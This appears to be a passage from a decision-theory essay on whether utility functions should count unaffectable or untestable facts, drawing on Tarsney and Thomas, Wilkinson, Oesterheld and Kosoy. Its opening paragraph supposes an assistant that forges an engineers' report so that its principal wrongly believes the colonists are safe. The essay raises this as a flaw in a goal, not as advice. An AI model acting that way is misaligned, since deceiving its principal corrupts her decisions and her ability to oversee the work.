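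Suppose the sender asks an assistant to manage the mission for her, and the assistant has accepted the critic's account. The assistant could satisfy its instructions by buying the cheap ship and forging the engineers' report before she reads it. She would believe the colonists were safe, both when she decided and ever afterwards. If she would object to this plan on hearing it in advance, the assistant has left out something she wanted.

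## Whether facts no action can change matter to a decision

Unlike the colonists, the boy who died in 1650 and the strangers 100 billion light-years away are beyond anyone's help. Someone might agree that those lives matter and still see no point in a utility function that counts them, since no decision can affect them. This argument doesn't depend on what anyone can observe. Whether it works depends on the form of the utility function, and it is easy to prove that it works for one common form.

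### Why a constant drops out

Suppose the utility of a world is U = A + B, where A depends only on things the agent can affect and B only on things the agent can't. The expected utility of an action a is then

E[U | a] = E[A | a] + E[B | a]

If the choice of action makes no difference to the probabilities of the facts behind B, then E[B | a] is the same number, b, for every action. For any two actions a and a′,

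E[U | a] − E[U | a′] = (E[A | a] + b) − (E[A | a′] + b) = E[A | a] − E[A | a′]

The constant b cancels, so A alone decides which action is better.

For example, a descendant of the farmer is choosing between two charities, which would do good worth 30 and 20 with her money. She thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the farmer beat the boy, and the beating would have a utility of −100, so b is −30 and the totals are 0 and −10. If she later decides the chance is 0.9, b falls to −90 and the totals become −60 and −70. The first charity is still ahead by 10, as it would be if she had never thought about the boy.

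The proof covers only facts that no one can influence. People can influence many undetectable facts, such as which of two identical vases is on the shelf. The proof also requires that U is a sum, that b is finite, and that the choice of action does not affect the probabilities underlying B.

### Old facts about present things

Nobody can change who made a vase, but a museum may still have a reason to find out, because the answer can affect whether the vase is worth protecting. The museum visitor in the earlier example valued an original at 10 intact and 1 broken, and a replica at 4 intact and 0 broken. Saving a vase that would otherwise break is worth 9 if it is an original and 4 if it is a replica. If the chance of an original is 0.75, saving the vase is worth 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 4 = 7.75, so a protective case that costs 6 is worth buying. If the chance is 0.25, saving the vase is worth 5.25,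 which is less than the case costs.

The potter finished her work long ago, but it doesn't cancel out when we compare options, because the value of what happens to the vase now depends on it. This utility function therefore can't be split into separate parts for the past and the present. Wilkinson mentions a similar case in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. If people's lives go better when they get what they want, the value of lighting a candle in an ancient Roman general's tomb can depend on whether he wanted candles lit there long after his death.

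### Average welfare

The proof relies on additive separability, which Tarsney and Thomas (2024) define for populations in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. On an additively separable view, each person contributes an amount that depends only on their own welfare (how well their life goes), and the value of the population is the sum of those amounts. Total utilitarianism is additively separable because it adds up everyone's welfare, but average utilitarianism isn't, because it ranks populations by their average welfare.

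Suppose 100 people whose lives nobody can affect all have welfare 5, and someone can add 10 people with welfare 7. The new average is

(100 × 5 + 10 × 7) / 110 ≈ 5.18

Adding them raises the average, so an average utilitarian should do it. But if the 100 people have welfare 9, the new average is

(100 × 9 + 10 × 7) / 110 ≈ 8.82

This time adding the ten new people lowers the average, so the average utilitarian should not add them. Their lives would be the same in both cases, and a total utilitarian would count them as an improvement of 70 both times.

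In general, adding n people with average welfare x to a background of N people with average welfare z changes the average by

n(x − z) / (N + n)

The change is an improvement only if x is greater than z.

### Large background populations

The numerator of that fraction, n(x − z), is also the value of adding the new people on a critical-level view, which subtracts a fixed threshold from each person's welfare and adds up the results. If the background is much larger than any group someone might add, N + n is nearly the same for every option, so average utilitarianism ranks the options as a critical-level view with threshold z does. Tarsney and Thomas prove this and work out how large the background must be.

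Suppose we can add either 1,000 people with welfare 5.1 or 10 people with welfare 9, and the background average is 5. With a threshold of 5, the first group is worth 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 and the second is worth 10 × 4 = 40, so adding the larger group is better on the critical-level view. The table gives the resulting averages.

| Size of the background | Average after adding 1,000 people at 5.1 | Average after adding 10 people at 9 |
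|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.091 | 5.364 |
| 650 | 5.061 | 5.061 |
| 10,000 | 5.009 | 5.004 |

The two views agree once the background exceeds 650 people. If the critical-level view gives the better group, of n₁ people, a value of v₁ and the other group, of n₂ people, a value of v₂, the general condition is

N > (n₁v₂ − n₂v₁) / (v₁ − v₂)

which here is (1,000 × 40 − 10 × 100) / 60 = 650.

Because of this agreement, an average utilitarian can ignore almost everything about the background, including its exact size, but still needs to know its average. If that average were 5.2, the 1,000 people would count as −100, and the 10 people would be the better choice however large the background was. Tarsney and Thomas prove a similar result for variable-value views, on which extra people count for less as the population grows, but they can't give a general size at which the agreement begins.

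They also estimate how many lives are already beyond influence:

| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| People alive now | Under 10¹⁰ |
| People who have ever lived | About 10¹¹ |
| Mammals of the past 66 million years | At least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Vertebrates of the past 500 million years | At least 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Future people, if today's population lasts until Earth becomes uninhabitable | About 10¹⁷ |

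The figure for mammals uses two deliberately low estimates, that 10¹¹ were alive at any time and that a tenth of them died each year. If a mouse should count for less than a person, we can weight the mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons. This cuts their total to about 10¹³, which is still a thousand times the number of people alive now.

If humanity spread through space, the future population could be far larger than any of these. But Tarsney and Thomas point out that the universe is at least 100 times as large as the part we can reach. If life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of it is probably beyond our influence. They are much less confident about this than they are about the animals.

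The size of the background can greatly affect what an average utilitarian should do. In one calculation, 10¹⁰ people with welfare 1 are alive now, and 10¹⁷ people with welfare 2 will live later unless a catastrophe prevents it. The chance of catastrophe is one half, and the background has an average welfare of 0. From Tarsney and Thomas's results, we can work out how much average welfare the present generation should give up to make the catastrophe one in a billion less likely:

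| Size of the background | Loss of present welfare worth accepting |
|---|---|
| No background | 0.000000002 |
| 10¹³ | 0.000004 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.02 |

A critical-level view with a threshold of 0 gives 0.02 regardless of the size of the background population. An average utilitarian should therefore accept a sacrifice ten million times larger because of animals that died before people existed.

Nobody knows the average welfare of the real background population. If it consists mainly of small animals that died young, Tarsney and Thomas think the average is probably close to zero and may be negative. If it consists mainly of advanced alien civilizations, the average could be almost anything.

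An average utilitarian's dependence on the background also lets other people influence her. In another of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, the Milky Way is full of average utilitarians and the Andromeda galaxy is full of total utilitarians. The Andromedans create an astronomical number of bland lives with welfare near zero and send proof. The background average is now about zero, so the average utilitarians have to act as if they were total utilitarians too. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a weighty objection, since nearly every agent can be exploited in some way.

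### The ancient Egyptians

An average utilitarian who is deciding whether to have a child should want to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit raised this objection in the early 1980s, and many philosophers have found it decisive because they think research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether someone should have a child today.

A large background population changes the objection but doesn't remove it. If the average includes 10²⁰ vertebrates, the ancient Egyptians barely affect it. But most of those vertebrates were fish, so a prospective parent would have to study the welfare of prehistoric fish instead.

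Wilkinson notes that if shared background events must never affect which outcome is better, a few other plausible assumptions imply that value is additive. So the cancellation proof can't persuade average utilitarians by itself, because it assumes that utility is a sum, which they reject. They need an independent reason to accept that assumption, and the Egyptology objection is meant to provide one.

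People who value equality have a reply, because whether a benefit makes a population more equal depends on how everyone else is doing. Tarsney and Thomas consider a view that subtracts a penalty for inequality from total welfare. With a penalty of moderate size and a huge background in which everyone has welfare 5, a person with welfare w contributes

w − ½|w − 5|

Raising one person from 3 to 4 is then worth 1.5, and raising another from 7 to 9 is worth 1. If everyone in the background has welfare 1 instead, the 5 in the formula becomes 1. The first benefit is then worth 0.5 and the second is still worth 1, so helping the second person becomes the better choice.

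This dependence seems reasonable within a town, where the effect of a surgeon's pay rise on inequality depends on what her neighbours earn. It seems less reasonable when the effect depends on how well off Egyptians were 4,000 years ago. An egalitarian could say that only inequality between people who share a society is bad. The Egyptians then wouldn't count, but contemporaries whom the choice doesn't affect still would.

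People who value variety have a stronger reply. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft paper, proposes that an experience adds less value when many similar experiences already exist. The paper gives the example of Michelangelo's *David*, which seems to have added more value to the world than any of its replicas. A simple version of the view has a fixed number of kinds of experience. If the experiences of one kind have total welfare x, they contribute

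x / (x + 1)

ignoring any effect on similar kinds. Suppose someone can create either 2 units of a familiar kind or 1 unit of a new kind. If neither exists elsewhere, the familiar kind adds 2/3 and the new kind adds 1/2. But if 9 units of the familiar kind already exist somewhere out of reach, 2 more raise its contribution only from 0.90 to about 0.92, so the new kind is much better.

Forethought accepts that this makes unaffected lives relevant, and considers it a merit of the view. If trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, it would be natural to take that into account before creating another. On this view, the Egyptians affect our choices only if their lives were like ones we might create, whereas average utilitarianism makes them matter whatever their lives were like.

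Wilkinson states the objection in terms of events that are both unaffected by a choice and *unrelated* to it. A potter's work is related to the choice of which vase to save, and an existing society is related to the choice of whether to copy it. The objection is persuasive against average utilitarianism because the Egyptians have no such connection to a modern child.

### Risk and the background

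Even if someone adds up everyone's welfare, lives she cannot affect may change her choices if she dislikes risk. Suppose her utility is the square root of the total value of the world, and she can have either a sure gain of 36 or an even chance of 100 or nothing. If nothing else of value exists, the sure gain has a utility of 6 and the gamble has an expected utility of 5. If the world already contains value of 1,000 that she cannot affect, the sure gain gives √1,036 ≈ 32.19 and the gamble gives about 32.39, so she should gamble.

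Wilkinson uses this kind of dependence to argue for what he calls fanaticism, the view that a gamble with any chance of winning, however small, is better than a given sure gain if its finite prize is large enough. Most people find this view hard to accept.

Suppose someone can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-1,000 chance of saving 2,000 lives. The total value of what happened in ancient Egypt is very uncertain and has no connection with the choice. Suppose also that, for any target for the total value of the world, each one-life range of values just below it has about the same small probability, d, because of the uncertainty about Egypt. Saving one life raises the total to the target if the total would otherwise be less than one life short, which has probability d. The gamble raises it to the target if the total would otherwise be less than 2,000 lives short and the gamble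 pays off, which has probability 2,000d × 0.001 = 2d.

The gamble is therefore more likely to reach that target. Christian Tarsney proved that if the uncertainty about Egypt is wide enough and has the right shape, the gamble is at least as likely to reach *every* target, and more likely to reach some. An option with that property is better on almost any theory of choice, however much a person dislikes risk. If facts about Egypt must not affect the ranking, the gamble must also be better when there is no uncertainty about Egypt. The same reasoning applies to probabilities far smaller than one in 1,000.

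The argument is valid, but someone who finds fanaticism less believable than the idea that events in Egypt matter to the decision can reject the claim that unaffected events never matter. Wilkinson also derives a lot from an intuition about Egyptians, since the premises imply almost all of expected value theory's rankings of options and so rule out most ordinary caution, including the square-root rule above.

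### Infinite backgrounds

Cancelling b makes sense only if b is finite. If the universe already contains infinite welfare, the total stays infinite whether someone saves a life or causes a famine. Subtracting one total from the other does not give a meaningful answer.

Infinite expected values cause trouble even when every possible outcome is finite. In a St Petersburg game, the prize is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so its expected value is infinite. Suppose one ticket lets its owner play this game if a coin lands heads, and another lets its owner play if it lands tails. The tickets are equally good. Now suppose the value of some distant region will exactly match whatever the heads ticket pays.

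| Total value | Probability with the heads ticket | Probability with the tails ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The rest of the table would continue the same way for both tickets. The tails ticket is now clearly better, although nobody can affect the distant region. Wilkinson, who adapted this case from other philosophers' work, responds that people should ignore only background events that are statistically independent of their options.

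Tarsney and Thomas suggest that an infinite background population might make average utilitarianism agree exactly with a critical-level view, but it is unclear how to define the average of an infinite population. The saturation view avoids infinite totals because each kind of experience can contribute only a limited amount. But if every kind already exists in infinite quantity, the simplest version of the view implies that no action can improve the world. Forethought suggests that additional lives could count for infinitesimal amounts, which would break ties.

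### Distant agents who reason alike

Choosing an action can change the probabilities behind B without affecting anything in B, because the choice can be evidence about what other people do. Oesterheld (2017) explains how in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, using a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter telling them that they all think alike about strange problems. Each person can either cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives the defector $5. They can't communicate, and each cares only about their own money.

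Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting. But if everyone defects they get $5 each, and if everyone cooperates they get $38 each. Let p be the probability that another player cooperates given that you do, and q the probability that another player cooperates given that you defect. Your expected winnings are

Cooperate: 19 × 2 × p = 38p

Defect: 5 + 38q

Cooperating has the higher expected value if p − q is greater than 5/38, or about 0.13. For perfect copies, p is 1 and q is 0, so the condition holds easily.

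Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, so it uses the same probability in both lines and recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory uses p and q, so it can recommend cooperating. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) adds that functional decision theory and some versions of causal decision theory also count this kind of evidence. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) warns that cooperating with an ordinary causal decision theorist would be foolish, because they would not cooperate in return.

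On Earth, people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. Oesterheld argues that this is different in a very large universe, which probably contains many agents who reason as we do but whom we can never meet. Suppose someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 to her, or use the same resources to create a flourishing society, which is worth 100 to distant agents with other values. Far away, an art lover whose world is already full of interesting things could relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little that she values.

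If the art lover's help would be worth 100 to the person who wants to reduce suffering, cooperating has the higher expected value for her when it raises the probability that the art lover cooperates by more than one percentage point. In the notation of the proof, cooperating lowers E[A | a] by 1 but raises E[B | a] by more than 1. The value of the distant region therefore no longer cancels out of the comparison, even though no signal or object passes between the two people.

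The main dispute is whether evidence of this kind gives anyone a reason to act. A causal decision theorist will say that the person's choice can't change the suffering far away, and that she has wasted resources to get good news about it. Even someone who accepts evidential reasoning has to estimate how closely her choices match those of agents she knows almost nothing about. Oesterheld calls the thesis extraordinary and says that much more research is needed. The Center on Long-Term Risk published some of the work, but according to its *Overview*, the topic is not currently a research priority there.

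Evidential reasoning also has no effect on people who care only about what happens nearby. If the first agent's utility function did not include the art lover's world, suffering there would add nothing to B, and the only effect of cooperating on her utility would be a loss of 1.

### Ignoring a fact and deleting it

Where the cancellation proof applies, a person can ignore B when making a choice and lose nothing. Deleting B from the utility function goes further and is less safe.

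One proposal is that people should evaluate only their own causal future, meaning everything their actions could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas show how this can go wrong for average utilitarians. Suppose Ann chooses first. She can create either one person with welfare 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or one person with welfare −1, who will live after Ben chooses. Ben can then create either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6. Ann and Ben each want the highest average welfare among people in their own causal future.

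| Ann creates | Ben creates | Average for Ann | Average for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at 0 | Three people at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| The person at 0 | One person at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| The person at −1 | Three people at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| The person at −1 | One person at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben will ignore that person and create one person at 6, which gives Ann an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben will create three people at 5, which gives her 3.5. She therefore creates the person at −1, although both would prefer the result in the first row. Ann and Ben have the same values and complete information, but they disagree because Ben's utility function no longer includes someone whom Ann's still includes.

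This could not happen if they added up welfare instead of averaging it. The person who died before Ben's choice would contribute the same amount to each of his options, so he would rank them the same way whether or not he counted that person. But deletion can still harm an additive utility function if people later gain new abilities.

Suppose a galaxy 20 billion light-years away has inhabitants. They are beyond the event horizon, so people on Earth can leave them out of their plans. Now suppose astronomers discover that dark energy is fading and that a broadcast of medical knowledge would reach the inhabitants after all. Sending it would use up 10 units of value and improve the inhabitants' lives by 700. People who had only ignored the inhabitants can count them again and send the broadcast, but people who had deleted them from their utility function would see a loss of 10 and no benefit.

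Deletion can even change a choice that people face before the discovery. If there is a 1% chance that dark energy will fade enough, and keeping a transmitter in working order costs 1, the expected gain from keeping it is

0.01 × (700 − 10) − 1 = 5.9

With the inhabitants deleted, the transmitter would only ever be an expense, and its owners would scrap it.

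## Whether a goal must be testable

People on Earth can affect the colonists, so the cancellation proof gives no reason to leave the colonists out of a utility function. Another possible reason to leave them out is that a goal may be sensible only if somebody could test whether it has been achieved, and nobody on Earth can ever test whether the colonists are well. The most developed form of this idea comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents can learn to act well by trial and error.

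Researchers in reinforcement learning usually assume that an agent receives a numerical reward at every step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines the claim that all goals amount to maximizing the expected total of a "received scalar signal". *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) starts from goals that do not fit this description. In one example, Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She usually can't see the result when it happens, and she may never see it.

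Alice could still find out, because people can measure whether someone in Africa is alive and well. Kosoy wants a theory that allows goals like hers but excludes goals whose success no experiment could reveal.

### Two buttons and no feedback

Kosoy's first example shows what goes wrong with the excluded goals. An agent has two buttons, + and −. Each press puts the world in a good state, with a reward of 1, or a bad state, with a reward of 0. The agent sees exactly the same thing either way. It knows that one of two hypotheses is true:

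| | Reward after pressing + | Reward after pressing − |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis T₊ | 1 | 0 |
| Hypothesis T₋ | 0 | 1 |

Both hypotheses give every observation the same probability, so the agent can never learn which is true. If it presses + a fraction f of the time, its average reward per press is f under T₊ and 1 − f under T₋. These add up to 1, so no strategy can average more than ½ under both hypotheses. No press does lasting harm, since the next press is a fresh chance to reach the good state. Kosoy compares the agent to a person, Alice, who cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition make no difference to anything else in the world.

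An agent's regret is how much less it earns than it would have if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. Bayesian regret is the average regret across the hypotheses, weighted by the agent's initial probabilities for them. An agent learns successfully if its regret per step approaches zero as it looks further ahead.

Kosoy multiplies the reward at each successive step by another factor of γ, a number just below 1, so later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, so the weights of all the steps add up to 10, and the initial state has a reward of ½. If the hypotheses are equally likely, every strategy has an expected total of 0.5 × 10 = 5. An agent that knew the truth would get 0.5 at first and 1 at every later step, for a total of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. The regret is the difference, 4.5. As γ approaches 1, the regret per step rises towards ½.

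Kosoy calculates regret from the hidden reward itself because replacing it with its expected value would ignore what the comparison agent knows about which states are good. Given everything the agent has seen, that expected value is always ½ here. The replacement wouldn't change the expected utility of any strategy, because the average of a conditional average is the overall average. But the comparison agent, which knows the truth, would also score ½ at every step, so the regret would fall from 4.5 to 0 although nobody had learned anything about the buttons.

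### Rewards that an experiment could estimate

Kosoy's solution is to attach rewards to instrumental states. An instrumental state μ gives the probability μ(o | h, a) of each observation o after any history h and action a. Two instrumental states are the same if all these probabilities match, so histories in the same causal state lead to the same instrumental state. The good and bad states in the two-button example have the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward.

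An instrumental reward function R gives a number to each instrumental state and meets two further conditions. It is continuous, so two environments that behave alike for a long enough time must have nearly equal rewards. It is also affine, which means that

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = pR(μ) + (1 − p)R(ν)

for any two instrumental states μ and ν and any probability p.

An example shows why Kosoy requires this. Device A's lamp shines red every time its button is pressed, and device B's lamp shines green. A third device, C, picks one of the two colours at random on the first press and keeps it. No experiment could distinguish C from a device chosen by tossing a coin between A and B. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 0, the coin toss has an expected value of 5, so C must also be worth 5. Anyone who gave C a different value would care whether the colour was settled before the first press, which no experiment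 could detect.

Kosoy's Theorem 1 connects these rewards to experiments. An experiment consists of a strategy π that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, and a rule r that turns the resulting record h into a bounded score. For every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment such that

R(μ) = E[r(h)]

where the average is over the records that π would produce in μ. The score is thus an unbiased estimate of the reward, meaning that it is right on average, although a single score can be well off. Conversely, the average score of any such experiment is an instrumental reward function.

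For example, suppose the reward is the average of the probability that a lamp lights after pressing button 0 and the probability that it lights after pressing button 1. The agent can't test both from the same starting state, because the first press may change the device. But it can toss a coin to choose a button, press it, and score 1 if the lamp lights and 0 if it doesn't. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the reward and the average score are both 0.6. Kosoy's general proof similarly splits the reward into a series of ever smaller pieces, each of which depends on a limited number of steps, and the agent picks at random which piece to measure.

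A test may ruin what it measures. Kosoy describes an agent that wants paperclips and has a closed box containing scrap metal, mechanical manipulators and a few destructive mice. Levers on the outside control the manipulators, and the sounds from inside give only hints of what is happening. Opening a shutter reveals the shape of the metal at that moment, but it also makes the manipulators thrash and destroy that shape. The agent's best strategy is to try out the levers, open the shutter occasionally to check the results, and otherwise keep it closed. Most of its reward then comes from paperclips it never sees.

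Kosoy proves that agents with such rewards can learn in a simpler setting, where they see which state they are in but not what it is worth. For example, a robot might have to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. Hiding the reward slows learning but doesn't prevent it. Ignoring other factors, the upper bound on the agent's regret per step shrinks as the cube root of (1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)) as the discount factor γ approaches 1, compared with the square root if the agent could see the reward. For γ = 0.999999, the cube root is about 0.024 and the square root about 0.004.

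These rewards also avoid ontological crises. Any state in any world model has an instrumental state, so the agent can keep applying the same reward function when its model changes, without a map like de Blanc's.

### What a sealed letter is worth

The affine condition is stricter than the requirement that utility be constant within each causal state, as the museum's sealed letter shows. Let ε be the probability that the museum will eventually open the letter and tell the visitor whether the vase is an original. Let O₁ and C₁ be the instrumental states for an original and a copy when the museum is certain to open it, and N the state when it never will. N is the same for both vases. For any ε, the two states are

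Original: εO₁ + (1 − ε)N

Copy: εC₁ + (1 − ε)N

Applying R to both and subtracting gives a difference in reward of ε × [R(O₁) − R(C₁)].

The visitor values an intact original 6 more than an intact replica. If the reward function matches that difference when the museum is certain to open the letter, it gives a difference of only 0.006 when ε is 0.001. With causal states, the visitor could keep the full difference of 6 for any ε above zero.

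The one attraction of this approach is that the value of the distinction fades gradually as the chance of evidence shrinks, instead of vanishing only when that chance reaches zero. But a visitor who wants the potter's own vase has no reason to want it a thousand times less because the museum will probably not open the letter. To keep a difference of 6 at ε = 0.001, the reward function would have to assign a difference of 6,000 when the museum is certain to open the letter.

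### From learning to goals

Kosoy presents the two-button example as a reason to define rewards by their observable consequences, without claiming that other goals are meaningless. As an argument about goals in general, it would go roughly as follows:

1. An agent should be able to learn to achieve its goal, so that its regret per step approaches zero whichever hypothesis is true.
2. If a goal depends on an undetectable distinction, there are two hypotheses that predict the same observations but make opposite actions best.
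3. No agent can learn to do well under both hypotheses.
4. An agent's goal should therefore not depend on undetectable distinctions.

The third step holds because the earnings under the two hypotheses always add up to 1. The second depends on which hypotheses the agent has to take seriously. Before launch, the senders can test the life support on the ground and watch it keep people alive. To recreate the two-button example, they would have to consider the hypothesis that the laws of nature reverse once the ship is out of contact, so that working life support kills the colonists and broken life support saves them. The senders will never observe anything that contradicts this hypothesis, but they can give it a very low probability for the same reason Yudkowsky gives for believing in the escaping photon.

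A Bayesian agent can act well on such a prior. If T₊ has probability p, an agent that always presses + gets an average reward of p per press, and its regret is 1 − p. That regret is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. The regret never shrinks with experience, so the agent has not learned in Kosoy's sense, but at p = 0.999 it has almost nothing to gain from learning. The Flying Spaghetti Monster is a much worse case than the colonists because we have no evidence about what would please it, so someone who cares about the Monster has only a probability of about one half to go on.

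Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) points out that an agent can be optimal on average over its prior without being optimal in the environment it actually faces. This is a good reason to want more than a sensible prior. If the senders' prior is badly wrong about what happens past the horizon, they will choose badly and nothing will ever correct them. That is a real disadvantage of caring about the colonists, because it limits how reliably the senders can help them, but it has no bearing on whether the colonists matter.

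The first premise also excludes too much. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes two environments in which the agent makes one irreversible choice between actions A and B. In the first, A leads to a reward of −1 forever and B to a reward of +1 forever. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The agent can observe its reward, but it learns which action was better only after it can no longer change its choice. No agent can guarantee low regret in both environments. If a goal had to be learnable, people could not sensibly want to avoid fatal accidents of unfamiliar kinds. Kosoy treats such traps as a problem for learning theory to solve, and undetectable distinctions could be treated the same way.

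The argument also cannot show that the excluded goals are meaningless. The agent in the two-button example has a regret of 4.5 only because one button is better than the other, and neither would be better if the hidden reward meant nothing.

The first premise is more plausible as a requirement on designs than on values. An engineer who builds an agent for someone else has good reason to want a proof that it will do well, and such proofs are much easier to get for testable goals. But if the agent's owner cares about the colonists and the engineer gives it a testable goal instead, the proof guarantees success at something other than what the owner wanted.

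### An agent that dies for its goal

Kosoy raises a difficult case against instrumental rewards. A robot bodyguard's goal is to keep someone alive. Assassins open fire, and the robot can stop the bullets only with its own body. Blocking them will destroy the robot, but may still be the best thing to do.

Kosoy's mathematics assumes that observations continue forever, so one way to represent death is a special observation that the agent receives at every step after it dies and never before. All deaths then have the same instrumental state and must have the same reward, d. Suppose the robot can throw itself to the left, where it will die stopping the bullets, or to the right, where it will die without saving anyone. Both choices lead to d, so the robot has no reason to prefer the useful death. Changing d doesn't help, because it changes the value of both choices equally.

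People also have goals they can't test themselves. A mother who buys life insurance wants her children to have the money after she dies. Her children will be able to tell whether the insurer paid, but she won't be there to see it. If a goal had to be one that she could test herself after any action she might take, she would lose her reason for buying the policy.

Kosoy considers three repairs. The first is to suppose that a dead agent becomes a "ghost", which still receives observations of the real world but can no longer affect it. An agent with a camera in a room might come to believe this just because a video that continues past its shutdown is easy to describe. Different outcomes after death could then have different rewards. Kosoy calls this construction very fragile and doubts that it would guarantee reasonable behaviour. The repair also makes the outcomes testable only by adding an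 observer who doesn't exist.

The second repair drops the requirement of learnability. The model can then include many dead states that all produce the same observation but have different rewards, and the robot can prefer the death that saves someone. However, this removes any guarantees about learning or regret. The agent would instead maximize expected utility under its prior. Kosoy considers this standard too weak, because it guarantees nothing in any specific environment, and also too strong, because the calculations are intractable.

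The third repair adds an advisor who knows about some of the traps. The agent can leave dangerous decisions to the advisor and so learn to avoid every trap the advisor knows about. While the agent is alive, its reward must be testable, and the agent must have a safe way to test it. Rewards for what happens after its death can be anything. Kosoy thinks it plausible that such an agent could have a limit on its regret, but left the proof to future work.

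Kosoy also speculates that people who give their lives for others are following advice of this kind from their society. This would explain self-sacrifice by individuals but not by humanity as a whole, unless there were other minds to consult. Kosoy finds that limit intuitive, but it is less intuitive if the last people on Earth could save all the other animals by dying, since the animals could not advise them.

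The second and third repairs both allow rewards to depend on differences that the agent will never observe. A theory that allows this for events after an agent's death needs another reason to forbid it for events after a ship crosses the horizon. The senders' survival doesn't seem to be such a reason, because it doesn't help them find out what happens to the colonists.

### Caring about computations

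Kosoy's later work moves away from tying rewards to observations. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that standard theories define utility on what an agent observes, though people arguably care about many other things, such as how many people have malaria. It lists this as an open problem and calls for a theory that can work directly with other kinds of utility function.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is Kosoy's main proposal for such a theory. Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a revision of it, with mathematics by Kosoy, and explains that the agent's rewards depend on which computations the universe carries out. The universe carries out a computation if its physical history is consistent with only one result. For instance, it has computed 7 × 9 if someone has worked out the answer or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. The theory also treats a person's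 experiences as computations.

On this theory, a colonist's brain counts for as much beyond the horizon as it would on Earth. The theory can also describe the whole history of a universe at once, so the agent can care about what the boy felt in 1650. The vase is a harder case because swapping it for a traceless replica need not change anyone's experiences. Its provenance would matter only if the agent cared about some other computation, such as one that followed the clay from the potter's hands to the shelf.

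In the original version, an additional computation could never make the world worse. This strange restriction meant that a colony full of misery could not be worse than no colony at all, and that the destruction of everything was always the worst possible outcome. It arose because the rule for working out which computations the universe performs always left open the possibility that it performs all of them. The 2025 revision removes the restriction by replacing the rule with one that makes it possible to conclude that some computations do not take place. The new rule is odd in a different way, because narrowing down what a program might output can add possibilities about whether the universe runs it.

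The goal of an agent of this kind can be legitimate even if no experiment can test it, but the agent has no guarantee of learning to achieve that goal. Ogren describes the missing connection to learning theory as the biggest hole in infra-Bayesian physicalism. Nobody has yet found a definition of regret under which these agents can learn, let alone proved a bound on that regret.

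## Human and AI observers who can tell different things apart

Kosoy's tests depend on what an agent can observe, so one agent may be able to test a goal that another cannot. Predictive quotients vary between observers in the same way. For example, the quotient for the daughter who moved abroad separates her being happy from her being unhappy, while her father's merges the two.

Differences in senses, memory and lifespan have the same effect. Laboratory tests can tell apart two vases that look alike. Someone who remembers the result of the museum's draw can distinguish outcomes that a companion who has forgotten it cannot. If the museum will open its sealed letter in forty years, a visitor who lives that long has a finer quotient than one who dies in thirty.

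### Four pots and two partitions

Suppose one of four pots is on a shelf. A person can see its shape. An AI system has no camera, but it can tell whether the clay came from a river or a quarry by measuring isotopes, which are variants of a chemical element with different masses. The person prefers tall pots.

| Pot | Shape | Clay | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tall | River | 8 |
| B | Tall | Quarry | 8 |
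| C | Round | River | 2 |
| D | Round | Quarry | 2 |

A partition sorts situations into classes that don't overlap. The two observers' partitions are:

- Person: {A, B} and {C, D}
- AI: {A, C} and {B, D}

One partition refines another if each of its classes lies inside a single class of the other. Neither the person's partition nor the AI's refines the other, because only the person separates A from C and only the AI separates A from B.

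A camera would make the AI's partition finer than the person's, with each pot in its own class. Her utility function then carries over easily, because each of the AI's classes lies inside one of hers and takes that class's value. A and B get 8, and C and D get 2.

The AI can now tell A from B, but the person has never ranked them. The translation gives them equal value only because she couldn't see the difference, so the AI would swap A for B to save a penny. Her 8 may even have been an average, if she would value a tall pot of river clay at 12 and one of quarry clay at 4 and thinks the two equally likely. Then 8 is right for a tall pot of unknown clay, but wrong for both A and B once the AI can tell them apart.

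If the AI instead had only a sensor that detects whether a pot is on the shelf, all four pots would be in one class. As with the museum's vases, giving that class an average value would leave the AI with no reason to object to a swap, even though replacing a tall pot with a round one would reduce the value to the person by 6.

With the original sensors, the AI's classes don't capture the person's values, since its river class contains both A, worth 8 to the person, and C, worth 2. If the AI's own goal is to preserve river clay, the person's classes don't capture that goal either, since each contains one pot of river clay and one of quarry clay. Only a constant utility function fits both partitions, because the person's classes require A and B to have the same value, and likewise C and D, while the AI's require B and D to have the same value.

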